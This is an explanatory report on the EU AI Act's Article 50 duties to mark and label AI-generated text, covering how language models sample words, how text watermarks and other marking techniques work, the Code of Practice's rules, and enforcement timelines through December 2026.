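# EU Rules for Marking AI-Generated Text, and Whether Watermarks Change Its Wording

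## How language models choose words and how the EU rules came into force

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that offer generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as machine-made. This requirement, in Article 50 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers images, audio, video and text. An image file or a PDF can record its origin in its metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file. A paragraph copied from a chat window into an email has no file to carry metadata, so the accepted method for marking such text is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers should not notice but a detector can test for.

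Legislators explained the duty in *Recital 133* of the AI Act's preamble. They wrote that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from human work, and they expected this to damage "integrity and trust in the information ecosystem". The dangers they listed were misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) repeats this list and adds that people who know a text or conversation comes from an AI system can make informed decisions about it. The Commission also hopes to protect democratic processes and the credibility of the media.

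None of these aims concerns style, but a text watermark works through the choice of words, so a rule about recognising text could end up changing its wording. Watermarks might change how language models phrase things, and so might the rules that call for them. These are separate questions, because a company can respond to a law by changing how its model writes without using a watermark. Both depend on how a model chooses its words.

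### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 150 English words take 200 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and builds a text one token at a time. At every step, the model processes all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called a probability distribution over the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

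Suppose a language model is continuing the sentence "The weather was cold and ..." and has only five words to choose from: "wet" with a probability of 0.30, "windy" with 0.25, "grey" with 0.20, "damp" with 0.15 and "clear" with 0.10. (A real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens.) The software lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so "wet" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.30, "windy" from 0.30 to 0.55, "grey" from 0.55 to 0.75, and so on. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the sentence continues with "grey".

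This procedure is called sampling. On another run the random number might be 0.12, and the text would describe the weather as cold and wet. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so two answers to the same question can diverge within a sentence or two. Developers can instead have the software always take the most probable token, and for some tasks they do, but in longer texts this can produce flat or repetitive writing.

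Because a language model chooses words by sampling, it could write many different texts in response to the same prompt even without a watermark, each with its own probability. If a watermarked answer contains "grey" where an unmarked one contains "wet", the difference may be due to chance. To show that a watermark changes the writing, a study has to show that it changes the probabilities, or that it changes how the random choices combine over many words or many answers.

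Developers can also adjust the probabilities before the draw. The usual control is the temperature, a number that sets how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. If *z*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the scores pass through unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token takes all the probability and chance drops out.

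A second quantity, entropy, measures how open the choice is. Its formula is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely words has 2 bits. For the weather sentence the sum comes to about 2.2 bits, which makes the choice about as open as one among four or five equally likely words. The next table works out the same example at three temperatures.

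| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| windy | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| grey | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| damp | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| clear | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Entropy in bits | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

After "2 + 2 =", a competent model gives "4" nearly all the probability. If "4" has 0.999 and one other token has the remaining 0.001, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. Temperature has little effect here, since "4" keeps roughly 97 per cent even at a temperature of 2. Most real texts lie between these two cases, and their entropy varies within a sentence. It is high where a writer could go on in many ways, such as at the start of a new sentence in a story, and close to zero in the middle of a well-known name, a quotation or a set phrase.

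A company can hide a pattern in the random draw. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number, and the results look like chance to anyone who does not know it. The company can derive that starting number from a secret key and the preceding words. The variation in wording then looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the text follows them more closely than it would by chance.

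One word proves nothing in such a check, but evidence accumulates over a few hundred words, though only where the software had more than one plausible word to choose from. After "2 + 2 =" it will print "4" for almost any random number, so the answer holds almost no trace of the key. A short factual reply therefore gives a detector much less evidence than a page of fiction, whatever the method.

### From the AI Act to December 2026

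The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions began to apply in stages. The Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories, and Article 50 sets transparency duties for the category that poses risks of deception. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the interval was meant to allow time for preparation. The law prescribes no particular technique, so companies needed more specific guidance on what to build. Recital 133 lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints as examples, and the techniques need to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

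Two documents fill that gap. One is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary set of practical measures that companies can sign up to. Drafts appeared in December 2025 and March 2026. The final version, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), came out on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began. The Code addresses providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and offer them under their own name, and deployers, who use such systems in their professional work.

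The European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, examined the voluntary Code and found it adequate, reportedly in July 2026. The Commission's official question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, confirms the finding but gives no date. Signatories may now rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply. Companies that do not sign it have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

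The finding that the code is adequate has limited legal weight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The preamble states that codes of this kind do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but an authority can still examine whether it does. The amendment also simplified the procedure, so the Commission no longer needs a formal implementing act to approve a code. It assesses the code, taking the Board's opinion into account, and may impose common rules of its own if it finds the code inadequate.

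The other supporting document is the Commission's Guidelines, its interpretation of Article 50. The Commission wrote them in parallel with the Code and published the *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) for comment on 8 May 2026. The final text followed on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. Because translating it into all the EU's languages would have taken too long, the Commission approved only the content at that point. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it explained that formal adoption would come once every language version was ready, and that the Guidelines would apply only from then.

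For some months, companies had to obey Article 50 while the European Commission's guidelines on it were available to download but not yet formally applicable. The official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers the translations and gives 5 November 2026 as the date of its last update. This fits reports that the Commission formally adopted the Guidelines that day, although the page gives no adoption date. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, reportedly published them on 12 November as C/2026/6005. The delay probably mattered little in practice, because the Guidelines are not binding even now. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

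The Digital Omnibus had a more tangible effect on the timetable. It dates from 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 was due to apply. For generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, it postponed the deadline for machine-readable marking by four months, to 2 December 2026. Legislators wanted to give providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". They delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those in certain regulated products, for much longer, until December 2027 and August 2028, because the technical standards were late.

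The extension covered only the marking duty. From 2 August, deployers had to label certain content, which means telling people openly that it comes from AI, and providers had to ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine. The extension also did not apply to new systems. A chatbot that was on the EU market in July could go on producing unmarked text through the autumn, while one launched in September had to mark its output from the first day. Content from before 2 August needs no label, although the Commission encourages deployers to add one where they can.

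These dates limit what anyone can infer from an unmarked text. A chatbot's answer from October 2026 may carry no watermark because its provider still had time under the law to add one. The dates also limit comparisons of how models wrote before and after August, because for older systems the legal duty and the watermark could start months apart, and providers were free to start early.

The transition period has ended. On 2 December 2026, Jarovsky (2026) wrote in the AI law newsletter article *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers of the older systems, too, must now mark their output in machine-readable form.

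## What Article 50 requires: marking, detection and labelling

Article 50 divides its duties between the provider, the company that offers an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a newspaper uses a chatbot to draft an article about a hospital closure, the chatbot's provider must make sure that the journalist knows the replies come from an AI, and that software can recognise the draft as machine-made. The newspaper must tell its readers that AI generated the text, unless someone there has checked its substance and the paper takes responsibility for it.

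In the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which holds the July text of the Guidelines, officials explain that several of these duties can apply to one system at the same time. The table lists those that matter for text. (Article 50(3), on systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, has no bearing on written output.)

| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | What it requires |
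|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | Tell them that they are dealing with an AI |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Anyone who may come across the output | Mark the output for machines and make it detectable |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Readers, viewers and listeners | Label deep fakes and certain texts on matters of public interest |
| Article 50(5) | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | The same people | Give the information clearly, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure |

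Under Article 50(5), information is clear if people notice it and understand it easily, and distinguishable if it stands apart from its surroundings. A line in the terms of use, or a notice under several layers of menus, does not meet this standard. The European Commission counts first exposure separately for each person, so a newspaper that labels an article on the day of publication and then removes the label would not meet the requirement for readers who arrive a week later.

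### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The duty in Article 50(1) applies to systems that interact directly with people in a two-way exchange. It covers chatbots, voice assistants, and agents that make bookings or negotiate for someone. It does not cover spam filters, translation tools or text auto-completion. It also excludes software that suggests replies to a customer service employee, provided the employee properly reviews and sends them.

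Providers may choose how to notify users that they are talking to an AI. One prominent notice before the conversation starts, such as a banner or the chatbot's opening line, is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders where users may grow attached or come to harm, as with AI companions or health advice. Providers must also design the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and saying it "uses LLMs" is too technical. A hidden watermark does not work as notice because the user cannot see it.

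No notice is necessary when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI, a test that comes from consumer law. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A code-review chatbot open only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website does not, even if most of its users have heard of chatbots.

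A notice of this kind may add a visible sentence to a reply, whereas marking can affect the reply's wording without the reader knowing.

### Why a mark needs a detector

Article 50(2) requires AI output to be both marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificial, and the European Commission states that meeting only one of these requirements is not enough. The duty exists to let people tell AI output from other content. If a provider watermarked every answer but kept the key and the detector to itself, the watermark would not help them do this, because no reader, journalist or researcher could find it.

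For every marking technique it uses, the provider must offer people who may come across the content a way to detect the mark. The result must show in readable form whether AI generated or altered the content. Providers should not process information about the content's creator for this purpose, because the duty concerns only how a text was produced.

For marking, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to verify a text opens the detection tool, so nobody has to warn the reader beforehand. The duty therefore mainly helps people who already have a reason to check, and a watermarked email can be forwarded many times without anyone learning where it came from.

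The technical solution must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. An effective solution produces marks that the provider's tools can detect and that people can use to recognise AI content. A reliable one identifies content accurately under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations or deliberate attacks. An interoperable one allows detection across different companies' systems. None of these requirements concerns the quality of the marked text, and Article 50 sets no limit on how far a mark may alter the wording, though providers have commercial reasons to keep their models' writing good.

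Interoperability looks especially difficult for text watermarks. The Commission would ideally like a publicly available, industry-standard detector that anyone can run on their own device. This is hard to reconcile with a watermark that depends on a secret key, because every copy of the detector would need the key or something that does the same job. For now, watermark providers may use their own detectors or shared ones, as long as these work with other companies' tools. The Commission wants this allowance to end once common standards exist. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026), the EU was still drafting the marking standards and the detailed rules on interoperable detection when the grace period expired on 2 December.

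Providers have more freedom over when they apply the mark. They can add it to the finished text, build it into the model, or apply it as the software chooses tokens. They may also rely on a mark from the company whose model they use, but they remain responsible for the result. Article 50(2) does not bind companies that supply only a model, though the European Commission encourages them to build marking in. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. A start-up that turns a downloadable model into a chatbot must add the marking itself if the model's developer has not.

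### Which texts need a mark

For the purposes of Article 50(2), text means a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and understand, including text that mixes human and machine writing. The main test is whether the output is meant for people to read. The European Commission reasons that the marking duty exists to prevent deception, so it does not cover content that people will not perceive, interpret or act on.

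Instructions that one AI agent sends to another, for example, need no mark as long as no person sees them. The same applies to an agent's intermediate reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. Some chatbots show users a version of this reasoning, which would seem to need a mark under the Commission's test, though the Guidelines do not discuss it.

Single words, image captions, interface labels and other short sequences are also exempt. Watermarks are hard to detect in such text because they leave almost no evidence in so few tokens. The Commission gives no minimum length, so it is unclear whether a one-line answer is exempt.

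Source code is exempt because its purpose is to run on a computer, even though programmers read it. A coding assistant's output often includes ordinary sentences too. According to a commentary on the May draft published by Conventus Law, the exemption covers comments inside the code but not separate explanations or README files, the introductory documents that accompany a program. Under the July text, comments can be exempt where they form an integral part of the code. The text does not mention README files. A reply with a function followed by three paragraphs of explanation would therefore be partly exempt and partly subject to marking.

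The exemptions also cover output that contains no new writing. A system that ranks existing articles for a reader does not have to mark them. Software that extracts figures from a company's files and arranges them in a table does not have to mark the table, but if it summarises the files, it has to mark the summary.

Although people read internal technical documents, the Commission exempts some of them on grounds of proportionality if they meet three conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions. It must be for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and the deployer's organisations. Nobody may intend to share it outside the company, and there must be safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as access controls. The exemption excludes consumer-facing systems, so a maintenance report can qualify if it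 comes from a closed factory system but not if it comes from a public chatbot. An internal memo about holiday entitlement would probably not qualify either, because it is not technical.

### Editing, rewriting and translation

Article 50(2) makes two exceptions for AI that works on existing text. They apply to systems that assist with standard editing and to systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. (There is also an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.)

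The European Commission uses "standard editing" to mean preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. This includes small changes to grammar, readability and format. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the text in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The inclusion of style matters for a rule about AI writing because a machine can change how a text sounds without changing any of its facts.

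Correcting grammar and spelling is clearly exempt, and so is minor stylistic polishing that leaves the substance, meaning, style and message unchanged. Paraphrasing needs a mark when it changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond such corrections. Users often make requests that are harder to classify, such as pasting in a stiff letter and asking for a friendlier one with the same content. Under the general definition, the new letter probably needs a mark, because a material change of style is enough. A company could argue from the paraphrasing example that style, structure and meaning must all change. The definition seems the better guide, but the Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

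The exceptions also depend on what the system does with each text. An application letter needs no mark if a chatbot only corrects its commas, but it does if the user then asks the chatbot to write a new opening paragraph. To use the exemption, a provider has to tell such requests apart, and some may find it easier to mark more text than the law requires.

Summaries always need a mark, even when everything in them comes from the original. AI translations do not, because the Commission lists them as minor alterations. This was a late change. According to the law firm Covington, the May draft listed both translations and summaries as substantive changes that require marking.

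In a translation, though, the model chooses every word, so the exemption cannot depend on how much of the wording is the machine's. It presumably rests on the idea that a translation preserves the author's meaning. This leaves a gap when one system writes an article in English and another translates it into French. The English text would need a mark, but a watermark in its choice of English words may not survive translation, and the second provider would have no duty to add a new one.

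### When a publisher must add a visible label

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake covers only images, audio and video, not text. For text, the labelling duty in Article 50(4) is much narrower than the marking duty. It applies when a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission treats a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Posting it on a company's internal network or in a small group chat does not count. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific or cultural developments that merit public debate.

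A provider's watermark does not replace the deployer's label, because readers must be able to perceive the disclosure without any tool. The organisation owes the duty to label, not the employee who typed the prompt. A social network that only carries someone else's text is not a deployer either, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

No label is necessary if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spell-check, a check by another AI system or a cursory approval is not enough. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must bear the ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and their identity and contact details should be easy for readers to find. The exception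 no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

The marking duty has no such exception, so many texts need a hidden mark but no visible label. The next table shows how both duties apply to text from a general-purpose chatbot, using examples based on the Guidelines.

| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the user or publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
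| A student's homework | Yes | No, the use is personal |
| A fantasy novel | Yes | No, it does not inform the public on a matter of public interest |
| A news summary that only the person who asked for it can see | Yes | No, nobody has published it |
| A newspaper's unchecked summary of an article on a town council decision | Yes | Yes |
| The same summary after the editor-in-chief has checked it | Yes | No |
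| An unreviewed translation of a political news article | No | Apparently yes |

The Commission's position on translation seems inconsistent. It exempts translations from marking, but gives a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of a text that qualifies for the editorial exception to labelling. That example would have little point if translations never needed a label. A newspaper that publishes unchecked machine translations of political reporting would therefore be safer labelling them.

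The European Commission's examples do not cover a press release that an AI drafts and an editor approves, but the rules are fairly clear. The AI provider must mark the draft, whatever happens to it later. Whether the company issuing the release must label it depends first on the subject. A release about new saucepans resembles advertising, which the Commission exempts from labelling unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A release about a product recall informs the public about consumer safety, so it needs a label unless the editor's approval involved real review.

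If the editor checked the facts and had the authority to reject the text, and the company openly takes responsibility for it, the release can appear without any visible sign of AI. Its wording may still carry whatever part of a watermark survived the editor's changes. Journalists who receive the release could find out that AI was involved only by running a detector, and they couldn't tell from the result how carefully someone had reviewed the text.

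### How much is technically feasible

Providers must meet the quality requirements for marking only "as far as this is technically feasible". The law also allows for cost, the limits of each kind of content and the currently accepted state of the art. These qualifications matter for text because some answers have very few words that can carry a watermark.

The European Commission treats feasibility as an objective question, so a small company cannot plead a lack of staff or money if a suitable technique exists. But no provider has to use a method that is not yet developed or available on the market, and the state of the art does not necessarily include experimental research. Providers must keep adapting their solutions as the technology improves.

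Cost can justify a weaker mark where the risk of deception is low and a stronger mark would add little. The Commission gives the example of an AI system in a car's navigation unit. If technical measures prevent the output from leaving the vehicle, metadata may be enough, even though it is less robust. A chatbot differs greatly because users can paste its answers anywhere.

The rules do not settle how weak a text watermark can be and still satisfy the law. A provider can plausibly argue that reliable marking is not feasible for a short factual answer, but that argument would be much harder to make for a two-page essay. The Guidelines set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. They refer providers to the Code of Practice, which the Commission considers in line with the state of the art.

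The Code matters even to companies that have not signed it, because the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. Signatories can leave out sections, but for those sections they lose the advantage of having signed. A provider may use an unusual watermark, but it has to explain why the watermark works well enough.

### Who must comply and who enforces the rules

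A company that offers a chatbot on the EU market has the same duties whether it is based in Paris, California or Shenzhen. The AI Act also covers providers whose systems are not on that market if people use the output in the EU. But the European Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there should not be enough on its own to trigger the duties. Deployers outside the EU must follow the labelling rules when they foresee that their content will circulate in the EU.

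National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, do most of the supervision. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, the Office also supervises AI within the very large online platforms and search engines that are subject to stricter EU rules. The Office therefore oversees marking for many of the best-known chatbots, because their developers train the underlying models themselves. A firm that builds its chatbot on another company's model usually answers to a national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

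Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation. They can impose fines and, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026), may also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, generally within 15 working days. For a large AI company, having to withdraw a chatbot from the EU could cost more than a fine.

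Fines for violating Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros therefore risks a fine of up to 300 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, which is 600,000 euros on a turnover of 20 million. Authorities also consider the gravity and duration of the violation, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. They may count measures taken under the Code in the company's favour. The 7 per cent maximum that some Chinese media reported for missing marks applies to practices the AI Act bans outright, as 凤凰网 pointed out.

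The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that the AI Office and national authorities started enforcement on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cited a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank which found that only eight of the 27 member states had notified a single contact point for market surveillance by March, although the deadline had been August 2025. Poland's new authority began work on 28 October 2026, and 凤凰网 described it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully in place. It can inspect companies, order them to fix or stop using a system, and fine them.

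On 17 September, the European AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and the transparency duties. Its agenda is evidence of planning rather than actual cases, although the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, thought it read like that of a regulator "already running a caseload". The Commission had already used other digital laws to deal with generative AI, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions a formal investigation the Commission opened in January, months before Article 50 applied. No authority appears to have announced a fine or an investigation under Article 50 itself by early December 2026. At that point, the marking duty had applied for only a few days to chatbots already on the market before August.

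## The kinds of mark and what the Code of Practice asks for text

If a chatbot writes a 300-word letter of complaint about a broken washing machine, software must be able to recognise the letter as machine-made. The Commission's Guidelines set no minimum detection rate and refer companies to the Code of Practice. Existing techniques limit what the Code can reasonably ask for.

To prepare for Article 50, the European Commission ordered a study of these techniques from Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) reviews the published research, most of it from 2023 or later, and sorts the techniques into five families: signed metadata, watermarks, marks built into a model's weights, logging, and detection that needs no mark.

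### Five ways to recognise AI text

Signed metadata offers the strongest proof. When the chatbot exports the letter as a PDF, it can attach a record that identifies the text as AI-generated. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the letter that changes if anyone alters a single character. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the letter came from that provider and nobody has changed it since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology companies founded in 2021.

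Correcting a single comma invalidates this proof, and if the customer copies the words into an email, the record stays in the PDF. Developers have tried to hide metadata in the text itself, using invisible Unicode characters. Puccetti considers this a possible approach, though still at an early stage. A simple script can delete the hidden characters, and software that reads the words from a screenshot doesn't capture them.

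A watermark survives copying because it is part of the wording. A detector needs the provider's secret key and the model's way of splitting text into tokens, but not the model itself. It gives statistical evidence, not proof. The watermark can survive moderate editing, but a thorough paraphrase may erase it. Someone who collects enough marked text may learn to imitate the watermark.

Most watermarks are part of the software that runs a model. This is a problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because anyone who runs the model can delete the watermarking code. Developers can instead build a mark into the weights. They can include watermarked text in the training data, so that the model learns to write with the watermark's pattern. Puccetti cites an experiment in which marking 5 per cent of the data was enough for statistically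 significant detection, and another that needed only 1 per cent. Developers can also add small random changes to some of the weights and keep a record of them as the key.

A mark in the weights remains when someone changes the surrounding code, but further training can remove it. It also tends to be weaker than an ordinary watermark, so detectors need longer texts, and several also need access to the model.

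With logging, the provider keeps a copy of everything its system writes. To check the letter, software searches this archive for similar passages and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Rewording the letter doesn't change the archived copy, so logging withstands edits better than any other technique. But Puccetti warns that storing every output conflicts with users' right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If users can delete their texts, the archive has gaps, and a failed search is only weak evidence that the system didn't write the letter. A match can also mislead, because the archive would contain a nearly identical text even if the customer wrote the letter and asked the chatbot only to correct the spelling.

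For images and sound, a provider can store a compact description of the content's distinctive features, called a fingerprint, instead of the content itself. Researchers have not developed this for text, because such features are hard to extract from writing.

Forensic detection looks for traces that models leave in their text, so it also works when a company adds no mark. Some detectors learn from large collections of human and AI texts. Others use a language model to measure how probable each word is, since AI text tends to contain more probable words than human writing. Services such as GPTZero and Pangram sell forensic detection. However, a positive result shows only that a text resembles AI writing. Paraphrasing can defeat detectors, developers can train a model to evade them, and a detector trained on news articles may fail on poems.

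### Why no single technique is enough

Puccetti rated each family on five-point scales. The table summarises four of these ratings. Those for editing refer to texts of about 200 words.

| Family | Detection | Editing it withstands | How hard the signal is to learn and copy | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Near-perfect while attached | None | Impossible without the private key | None |
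| Watermark | Very high | A moderate share of the words | Partly possible, with considerable expertise | Mild, not noticeable |
| Mark in the weights | High | A moderate share of the words | Possible with many marked and unmarked texts | Mild, not noticeable |
| Logging | Very high | A large share, but less than half | Partly possible, with considerable expertise | None |
| Forensic detection | High | A moderate share of the words | Possible with many AI and human texts | None |

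These ratings are one expert's judgement of the literature and have not been peer reviewed, and each covers many different techniques. The "high" rating for forensic detection looks generous, because Puccetti also reports that such detectors do well on curated test sets but not in real applications.

The last column concerns the wording of AI text. Metadata, logging and forensic detection leave the wording unchanged, while watermarks and marks in the weights affect the choice of words. Puccetti believes readers cannot notice the effect, but this too is a judgement about whole families of marks, and some watermarks are designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

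Puccetti concludes that no family meets all the legal requirements, partly because withstanding edits conflicts with preventing forgery. Suppose a chatbot writes a page of advice that includes the words "do not take this medicine with alcohol", and someone deletes the word "not". A watermark that withstands editing survives the change, so a detector will attribute the dangerous version to the chatbot's provider. A mark that breaks at the slightest change prevents this kind of forgery, but anyone can remove it with a small edit.

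Combining a watermark with signed metadata does not fully solve the problem, because the forger can remove the metadata, change the sentence and leave the watermark in place. A careful reader might find the missing metadata suspicious, but text innocently copied from a chat window has none either.

Puccetti nevertheless recommends both techniques for general-purpose chatbots, with logging and forensic detection as possible additions. Puccetti favours metadata for sensitive documents, such as AI-written medical reports, and marks in the weights for open-weight models.

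### The Code's rules for text

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is likewise based on the view that one technique is rarely enough. The AI Office appointed six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, to lead the drafting. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and other groups took part, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, which has the same title as the Code.

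The Code's central distinction is between containerised and free-form text. Containerised text sits in a file format that can carry metadata, such as PDF, Word or HTML. Signatories must mark it with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text is a bare sequence of characters, such as an answer in a chat window. It cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The complaint letter therefore needs both marks if the chatbot exports it as a Word file, but only a watermark if it appears in the chat.

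Signatories do not have to watermark "very short text", currently defined as fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because existing techniques are at least basically reliable at that length, and they expect it to fall as methods improve. The threshold is cautious, given that Puccetti reports that researchers often test techniques on texts as short as 30 to 50 words, below which performance drops sharply.

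The 200-token threshold gives signatories a number that the Guidelines lack. It also lets many everyday chatbot answers go unmarked, since a 100-word reply in a chat window has no metadata and falls below the threshold for a watermark. Providers may watermark short replies anyway, because the software usually cannot predict an answer's length and it is simplest to apply the watermark from the first word.

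The word "imperceptible" is the closest the Code comes to limiting what a watermark may do to a text's wording. A watermark may alter the choice of words as long as people cannot perceive it.

Logging is optional, and signatories cannot rely on it alone. Those who use it must record only the system's output, let users control what is stored and for how long, and delete the records securely once they have served their purpose. Forensic detection is also optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the legal requirements. The Code has no separate rule for marks in the weights. According to aicentral's newsletter commentary *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, open models were expected to carry such marks under the March draft. The final Code only encourages model developers to build in watermarking for the companies that use their models.

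Signatories must also try to preserve metadata already in the files their systems process, and their terms of use must forbid tampering with it. These rules do not cover watermarks, so if someone asks a second chatbot to rewrite a watermarked letter, that chatbot's provider has no duty to preserve the original watermark. The new version would normally need its own watermark, though.

A provider may replace these layers with other techniques, or even a single one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it may rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review.

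### What the four requirements mean

Article 50(2) calls for marking and detection that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Before the first draft of the Code appeared, Thomas Souverain, an AI ethics researcher at the French research organisation CEA, tried to turn these words into measurable tests. In *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), he argued that the words' everyday meanings overlap. A "reliable" watermark, for instance, could be one that a detector finds accurately, one that is hard to remove, or one that does not spoil the model's answers.

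Souverain's solution was to give each word one meaning. Reliability is a statistical measure of how confidently a detector can find the watermark. To test robustness, testers would try to erase the watermark or copy it onto other text. To test effectiveness, they would compare the quality and variety of the model's answers with and without the watermark, and consider how easy the method is to implement. Puccetti and the drafters of the Code used the same words differently, as the table shows.

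| Requirement | Code of Practice | Puccetti | Souverain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | People can obtain and understand the detection result | The technique tells AI text from human text | The model still writes well, and the watermark is easy to add |
| Reliability | Detection is accurate on unaltered text of various lengths and kinds | The technique works across subjects and is hard to forge | The watermark is statistically detectable |
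| Robustness | Detection stays accurate after ordinary changes and attacks | The technique has a sound basis and withstands editing | Attackers can neither erase nor copy the watermark |
| Interoperability | Detection works across different companies' systems | One detection approach covers all providers and techniques | Techniques are comparable, usable at scale and able to share information |

Only Souverain counts writing quality as a legal requirement. Puccetti treats it as desirable but not required, and the Code's definition of effectiveness concerns the detector's users rather than the quality of the text. A watermark that made a chatbot's prose slightly duller could therefore meet all four of the Code's requirements.

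Souverain found that no existing approach meets all four criteria, though the comparison covers only three because there was too little evidence to assess interoperability. Unlike Puccetti, Souverain sees marks in the weights as the most promising direction for research, since they seem to have little effect on quality and to survive model compression. But they become harder to detect after further training or merging with another model, which is a serious weakness for open models.

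Under the Code, companies must measure reliability by error rates. They must test the detector on their own marked output and on other content, using texts of different lengths and subjects and, where possible, material not used to train the system. For robustness, they repeat the measurements after changes such as swapping words, inserting characters, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back. They must also consider deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. Puccetti found that resisting removal conflicts with resisting forgery, and Bontcheva and colleagues ask only for the "best possible balance" between the requirements.

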